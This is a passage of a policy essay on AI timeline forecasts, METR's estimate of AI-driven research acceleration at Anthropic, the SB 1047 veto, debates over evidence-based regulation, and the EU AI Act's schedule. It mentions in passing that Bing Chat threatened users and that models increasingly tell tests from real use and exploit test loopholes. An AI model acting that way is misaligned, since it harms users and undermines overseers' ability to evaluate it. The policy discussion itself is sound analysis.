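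The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved the median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

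On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

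Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

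If so, AI progress was about 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new percentages too.

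Lifland and colleagues then projected the date in several ways. Most of the simple methods gave dates between July and December 2027, and one gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The date was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May 2026. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

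Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Nextgov/FCW, a news site about government technology, reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

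### How strong the new evidence is

METR's result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it contributed a speedup of about 1.3, which is much less alarming than 1.7. Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

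Public test scores provide some support. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the earlier rate. However, METR's measurement used Anthropic's own version of this index, so the two results are not independent.

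Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. Anthropic's researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if AI lets them produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. Counting this extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the speedup, but Tadepalli's objection is about compute for experiments.

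Some of the projections also rely on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review from the research organization RAND, describes a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but thought they had been 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

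AI is probably speeding up research at one leading company. It is much less certain that the speedup is as large as 1.7 or that it will keep growing. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### AI as a normal technology

The main opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares their view with AI 2027 and explains why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

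The case for slower adoption relies partly on history. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. A factory or hospital that wants to use a new technology has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. People who expect faster adoption reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital. They also argue that a very capable AI could help organizations adopt it.

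Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of social transformation will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on capability. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions need serious reform, so they want governments to find ways to make trials faster and more efficient.

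They also question whether AI is close to automating research. Most tests of recursive self-improvement use tasks whose answers a computer or a person can easily check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and its results on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

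This directly challenges the most important step in AI 2027, because the multiplier goes from 4 to 25 only after AI acquires research taste. In the typical run of the full model that Lifland and colleagues matched to METR's figures, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model estimates research taste from the speed of progress, while Kapoor and colleagues had reviewers read what the agents wrote. The reviewers' test is more direct, but it covers one generation of agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better ones.

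Kapoor and colleagues recommend many defenses against AI risks, with more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can keep treating patients when its computers fail, whatever the cause. Such measures are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2040. They help less against an AI that escapes its developer's control, so people who consider that likely will also want limits on AI development.

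### What slows capability and what slows only its effects

Some obstacles slow AI progress itself, while others only delay its effects on society. Lawmakers need to distinguish between them, because a model can be dangerous even when almost nobody uses it yet.

Experiments and computing power limit capability itself. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

*speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45*

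Doubling research labor alone, for example by adding AI researchers, makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling both labor and computing power makes it twice as fast. If computing power stays fixed, going ten times as fast takes about 66 times as much research labor. AI could supply a lot of labor, since a company can run many copies of a model, but the copies need computing power too. If the formula is roughly right, very fast progress is possible but requires either an enormous number of AI researchers or many more chips.

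AI's weakness at open-ended research would also limit its capability. The RAND review describes the view that such bottlenecks will persist, so a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence. Critics reply that very capable AI could find ways around the bottlenecks.

Slow adoption mostly limits AI's effects outside the companies that develop it. Clinical trials delay new medicines, and liability rules delay AI in hospitals, but neither stops an AI company from using a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. Progress inside the companies could therefore be very fast while the economy looks much the same, and people outside would see little of it until the companies decided to release something.

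Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with job losses, but much less extra time to deal with hacking, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model and does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Attackers still face practical obstacles, and defenders may have the same tools. The normal-technology position is therefore a good argument against rushing labor policy, but a weaker one against preparing for theft or misuse of a frontier model.

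### Planning for the shorter timelines

The RAND review advises tying security rules to demonstrated abilities, so governments would not wait until a system is widely used. An AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. The review also advises basing safety and security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building testing facilities too early.

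These two pieces of advice fit together if governments build the means of testing early and restrict only the capabilities that testers find. This can work when tests give a clear result, as they did when they showed a jump in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Results about AI research are harder to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and an outside evaluator with extensive access can disagree about this, a regulator and a company could argue about it in court for months.

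The measurements may also become less useful when governments most need them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A rule that requires a capability to be demonstrated can't take effect until tests can demonstrate it. Partly for this reason, the RAND review favors using measurements to prompt a fresh assessment instead of an automatic response.

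Planning for short timelines has costs if they turn out to be wrong. The RAND review lists several:

- Compliance can be easier for large companies than for startups.
- Limits on open-source development can concentrate power in a few companies.
- Rules can block tools that people would use for defense.
- Restrictions can discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never made.

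A government that planned only for superhuman AI in 2027 would also cancel projects that help only if it arrives later. A four-year program to train AI inspectors, for example, would be nearly worthless if superhuman AI arrived in 2027, but might be the most useful thing the government did if it arrived in 2033. Mowshowitz takes the short timelines seriously but still thinks a good plan needs a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

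Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again, which is a reason not to tie a law closely to any one forecast. A legislature that started a bill in response to the first forecast could have been debating it when the group moved its dates later, and might have dropped it shortly before the group moved them earlier.

The review's advice is therefore sound for testing and expertise, which are useful on almost any timeline, but much weaker for expensive restrictions, whose value depends on the date. Lifland and colleagues, however, call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Accepting such restrictions is reasonable for someone who shares both their forecast dates and their view of the danger, but less so for someone who shares only the dates.

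### From a forecast to a legislative calendar

Suppose a member of Congress introduces an AI bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. It passes a year later and takes effect a year after that, in January 2029. The table compares those dates with the forecasts.

| Date | The bill | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Introduced | |
| February 2027 | In committee | Lifland and colleagues' full model: median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, given a 1.7 speedup |
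| July to December 2027 | Under debate | Most of their simple methods: Superhuman AI Researcher |
| January 2028 | Passes | 35–65% chance that AI already beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| During 2028 | Waiting for its start date | Sentinel: superhuman AI, at about this time |
| End of 2028 | Still waiting | Mowshowitz: would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by now, without a deliberate slowdown |
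| January 2029 | Takes effect | |

If the November forecasts are right, the law would take effect one to two years too late to govern the first Superhuman AI Researcher. Passing it faster would help only a little, because even if Congress passed the bill in six months and it took effect immediately, that would be July 2027, within the range of forecast dates. To be reasonably sure of having something in place before then, a government would have to use powers and staff it already has.

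If the forecasts are several years too early, the ordinary timetable for regulation is fast enough. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND review gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Most other forecasts have moved earlier since then, but the survey shows how widely informed people's forecasts can differ.

A lawmaker might give only a 10% chance to the November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The lawmaker should then expect the forecast to be wrong, but a 10% chance is still too high to ignore, because governments routinely prepare for wars and attacks that they consider unlikely.

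The arrival of such an AI is also not the same as a disaster. Suppose the lawmaker thinks it would lead to serious harm in one case out of five. The chance of harm on the fast timeline is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. A measure that helps only in that case is worth its cost if

*harm prevented > cost ÷ 0.02*

or 50 times the cost. A reporting rule that costs $10 million would have to prevent $500 million of harm, which is plausible if it gives officials a few months' warning of a major cyberattack. A restriction that costs $50 billion would have to prevent $2.5 trillion, so the lawmaker would need much better evidence that it works. These numbers are invented, and a measure that is also useful on slower timelines has a lower bar to clear.

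The measure also has to start in time. A rule that takes effect in January 2029 prevents none of the harm that happens in 2027 or 2028, so the 10% chance supports only measures that can work within months, such as hiring testers under an existing budget or agreeing with companies on early access to their models. The lawmaker could also split the bill, so that its reporting duties begin when the president signs it and its more expensive requirements begin in 2029, after Congress has seen the reports.

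## California's SB 1047 and the argument that there would be time

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have regulated AI models more powerful than any that then existed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters wanted rules in place before anyone had proof of danger. Some opponents replied that lawmakers would still have time to act if the danger turned out to be real.

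### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The first figure is a compute threshold, a trigger based on the number of operations used in training. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would stay in the statute.

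The purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
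- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it privately for much beyond training and testing. The ban would therefore have applied to a company that kept a dangerous model to itself and used it for research, as OpenBrain does in the AI 2027 scenario.

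Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. From the same date, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

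Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed a first version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day. This took 204 days, less than half the time Congress took for its measure on AI training for purchasing staff. Under California's usual rule for new statutes, most of the duties would have begun in January 2025, less than eleven months after Wiener introduced the bill.

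The bill changed a good deal. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by its supporters, describes an earlier version that also covered other models with similar capabilities. In June, the bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a dangerous model, but this requirement later became a duty of reasonable care. The starting date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026.

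Legislators knew they were acting ahead of the evidence. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could cause a critical harm. Wiener went ahead anyway because, he said in a remark quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, "we have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen".

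### The governor's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's scope and the evidence behind it.

Newsom argued that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a very large one, or more so, and that a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

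Newsom argued that too little was known about AI's risks and how to prevent them. AI was still in its infancy, and methods of preventing catastrophe were changing quickly. The bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how AI's abilities were developing and where they were heading. State and federal agencies were already examining the risks, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known dangers of AI in the previous 30 days. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

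Waiting does not by itself fix a bill that covers the wrong models. If computing power is the wrong measure of danger, it will still be the wrong measure in two years, and the remedy is to redraft the bill. Newsom had a good point about small models. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. Starting in 2027, the agency could have lowered the threshold for training operations, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature changed it.

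The complaint about settings is weaker for this kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use the same general-purpose chatbot that others use for homework, so a law limited to high-risk settings could miss the danger entirely.

Newsom asked for an analysis of the trend, which experts can produce in months, rather than proof of harm. He was therefore arguing for a short delay and a better bill, and his veto gives less support to people who want to wait until AI has done serious damage.

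### Three beliefs about being too late

While the bill was pending, the policy analyst Dean Ball made a fuller case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared, lawmakers could write a more precise bill, probably in the federal government, which he considered better suited to the task. He also argued that passing SB 1047 on the basis of mostly speculative risks would set a bad precedent for other new technologies.

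Supporters answered that by then it would be too late. To believe that, Ball wrote, a person has to accept three things together:

1. Future models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models adequately.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Control could fail in four ways. The most advanced model might be open-source from the start, so that anyone could download it. A company with a closed model might supervise it badly. Open-source developers might catch up with a dangerous closed model and release their own version anyway. Or a malicious group might build a dangerous model.

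Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes capable of useful hacking could quickly do a great deal of harm. He thought poor control much less likely. Companies with closed models can monitor their customers and cut off those who misuse the models. Meta and Mistral, the main Western open-source developers, would have to be reckless to release a model after a similar one had proved dangerous. A hostile state might build a dangerous model, but a lawsuit from California's attorney general would be unlikely to deter it.

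He was most confident that governments would react. During the pandemic they took sweeping control of the economy within weeks. The federal government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to seize a laboratory's computers without waiting for Congress.

Someone can reject waiting without holding all three beliefs in this form. They need not expect a sudden leap if steady progress is faster than lawmaking. In the UK institute's tests, AI systems went from apprentice-level hacking tasks to some expert-level ones in about two years, with no single jump, and many laws take that long to pass and take effect. Progress that seems gradual to a company's staff may also look like a leap to everyone else.

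Even governments that take AI danger seriously could respond too slowly. Ball pointed to SB 1047's progress as a sign of how eager politicians were to regulate. That is fair, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after it won large majorities in both houses, though evidence of real danger might well have changed his mind. The pandemic example also supports both sides, since governments acted within weeks but the virus was already spreading. Ball's point about existing powers is better, because governments could use them without first drafting and passing a law. Governments could close a data center this way, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

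Some failure of control seems necessary, since somebody or something has to use the dangerous ability. But one failure at one company may be enough, however careful the others are. For closed models, Ball mostly discusses monitoring customers, which does not help once a thief has copied the model.

The three beliefs also affect one another, which matters because the argument depends on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a leap has a 30% chance, each of the four ways of losing control has a 10% chance, and a late government response has a 30% chance. If all of these are independent, the chance of losing control in at least one way is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and

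*chance of all three = 0.3 × 0.34 × 0.3 ≈ 3%*

These probabilities are probably not independent. A developer that did not expect a leap will have no safeguards ready for it, and the government will have less time to respond. If a leap raises the chance of poor control to 50% and the chance of a late response to 60%, the result is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show how easily dependence can triple the answer.

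A leap could also make the other two less likely, as Ball roughly expects. Governments may hurry and open-source developers may hold back if everyone can see a frightening new ability, but neither has a reason to if only the company knows about it. Whether there would be time therefore depends a good deal on whether outsiders find out, which SB 1047's incident reports and testing records would have made more likely.

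As with short AI timelines, even a 3% chance can justify a rule that imposes a light burden. Ball's conclusion that the combination is unlikely is therefore a stronger argument against a restriction that imposes a heavy burden than against a reporting duty.

Ball later moved in this direction himself. After helping to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years and that AI use in bioweapons research was a real threat. He now supported SB 1047's successor, SB 53. New "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, had impressed him. The new bill was also milder. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

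Ball still opposed large steps. He told Wiblin that regulation creates path dependency, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. For example, a law written to stop AI from escaping human control might damage open-source AI, which Ball thinks could prevent a few enormous companies from becoming too powerful. He expected compute thresholds to become outdated and preferred to regulate companies instead of models.

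Ball changed his mind within about a year when the evidence changed, as his essay predicted people would. But the law he came to support mainly requires companies to disclose information, and such a law is most useful before everyone agrees about the danger.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that AI policy should be "evidence-based", but they meant different things by it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. *A Path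 for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, made the more limited claim that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

A high standard makes sense for a costly rule that may be hard to repeal, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a poor sample, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. If each flight had a one-in-ten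 chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 39% of the time.

They then distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI, while process regulation limits how they do it. In food regulation, ingredient bans are substantive rules and nutrition labels are process rules. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule such as a duty to report incidents, because the reports would supply evidence that lawmakers might otherwise never get.

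By this definition, much of SB 1047 was process regulation, since it required developers to publish protocols, keep testing records, undergo audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive regulation. The shutdown requirement went further than Casper and colleagues propose, because they would only require developers to document whether they have a shutdown procedure. Newsom's demand for better evidence was a reasonable objection to the ban, but he had to sign or veto the bill as a whole, so his veto also blocked the reporting requirements.

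The distinction also affects his complaint about computing power. An error can block a harmless product if a compute threshold decides which models a company may release, but Casper and colleagues point out that it causes only some unnecessary paperwork if the threshold decides who must register with the government. A compute threshold still misses small, dangerous models, whatever kind of rule it triggers.

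They list fifteen process rules that governments could adopt, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports on security. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Writing risks down can also change how a company behaves. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. A legal duty to document risks removes that choice and lets a court compare one developer's precautions with another's.

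The obvious objection is that fifteen requirements are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. That is less reassuring for smaller companies that have made no such promises, and a yearly outside assessment costs far more than a registration form. Critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. The reply is that this would happen only if lawmakers concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary. Evidence-based policy should work that way, although officials can misread reports.

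Casper and colleagues' argument about motives is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and report that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had business ties that it did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weak, because tobacco companies were casting doubt on evidence that smoking was already killing people, whereas researchers in 2024 had much less evidence about AI catastrophes.

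Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early could entrench a bad rule and waiting could leave society exposed. The dilemma is mostly about the same missing information. Their 2026 edition traces it to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies knowing much more about their models than governments do. More time will not necessarily fix either problem. Testing models before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. If a legislature waits a year for clearer test results, the results could be less clear by then.

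Several governments have started to require safety disclosures and incident reports. These measures may help, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge, and their report recommends no particular policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, goes a little further, concluding that policymakers could greatly help research by establishing reporting from frontier developers.

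### The study that followed the veto

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three of them led the study he requested: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report came out on June 17, 2025, 261 days after the veto, which was 57 days longer than the legislature had taken to pass the bill.

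In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any particular bill, but they do not think lawmakers must wait until they observe harm. They count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as good evidence. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This example shows that a prediction can be good enough to act on, but predictions about AI may not be as good, since physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands large AI models. The report also describes the science of testing AI as immature, and notes that some experts think the gravest risks are decades away while others think they could arrive within months.

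AI companies' risk assessments changed after the veto of SB 1047. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

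This supports Ball in some ways. The ability did not appear suddenly, the companies gave some warning, and Anthropic acted without a new law. But Anthropic added its safeguards only about three months after its first warning, and even California's legislature took more than twice that long to pass SB 1047. The public had the warning because companies chose to publish it, and a less open company could have kept quiet.

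Bommasani and colleagues recommend several measures for getting such information more reliably:

- public disclosure of safety practices and tests
- legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and for whistleblowers
- a system for reporting harm after release
- thresholds that officials can revise, or replace with a better measure

Most of this resembles the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted, yet Bommasani, Li and three others who worked on the California report had also signed the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticized. The two groups' argument over "evidence" makes their disagreement about reporting look larger than it was, though bans on release remained a harder question.

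The report comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball's on path dependency. He worries that early laws will lock in a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues point to the history of the internet, where early technical decisions stayed in place even as their risks became clear. If engineers' early choices are also hard to reverse, waiting does not keep every option open. This is a good reason to assess risks early, but it does not show which designs lawmakers should require, and a wrong requirement could last just as long.

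California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047's duties would have begun. During that year, developers of the largest models did not have to send the state the incident reports that SB 1047 would have required.

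## The EU AI Act: passed early, then partly postponed

The European Union started on its AI law almost three years before California took up SB 1047. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of some of them.

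### The timetable

The Council, which represents the member governments, gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's history of the law. That was 37 months after the proposal, compared with an average of about 20 for EU laws in that parliamentary term.

The table compares the original start dates, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the current ones, from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. "High-risk" AI means AI whose use could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

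| Stage or duty | Original date | Current date | Years from proposal to current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | Same | 3.3 |
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2, 2025 | Same | 3.8 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Same | 4.3 |
| Fines for breaking those duties | August 2, 2026 | Same | 5.3 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 6.6 |
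| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 7.3 |

If a legislature proposed a bill in January 2027 and followed the AI Act's schedule, regulators could first fine a model developer in the spring of 2032.

### How general-purpose models got into the law

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and left most others alone. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it does not fit easily into any of the risk categories (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

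Some legislators had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a campaign group's account of the lobbying, dates the debate in Parliament to the summer of 2022. In December, the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. The group blames this on intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the businesses that use their models to be responsible.

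Parliament's version of the bill, adopted in June 2023, included separate rules for general-purpose models. Gstrein and colleagues describe these rules as among the most controversial parts of the negotiations. The negotiations ended in a compromise in December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

Negotiators therefore had to reopen a bill about uses of AI because of a technology that its drafters had not planned for. They were lucky that the bill was still unfinished. Even so, it took 44 months to get from ChatGPT's release to rules that the Commission could enforce. Reaching a deal took about 12 months, completing the formalities and bringing the law into force took another 8, and the remaining 24 were spent waiting for start dates that legislators had chosen themselves.

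Starting early gave the Commission a bill to amend and negotiators who already knew the subject, which is a reason to doubt that it should have waited until 2023 to propose anything. But the rules for models had to fit into a framework built for something else, and some of the definitions still fit badly.

### Duties for the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the EU identifies mainly by a compute threshold. A systemic risk is one that arises from a model's unusually advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. Developers of these models must:

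- notify the Commission when they know they are developing one
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- protect the model against theft and attack
- report serious incidents

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these duties are meant to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. This part of the Act therefore covers largely the same dangers as SB 1047.

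Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties were binding but the European Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Now its AI Office can demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or have it recalled, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission describes these powers as a backup to "technical compliance dialogues", its term for regular discussions with developers about their safety practices. During the first year, the AI Office held such discussions and built up the staff and procedures needed for enforcement.

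That year was useful preparation, since the Office now knows whom to call and what to ask for. It is less clear whether it has enough people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that such a small office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and use its powers early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

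The EU also faces political pressure not to use them. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

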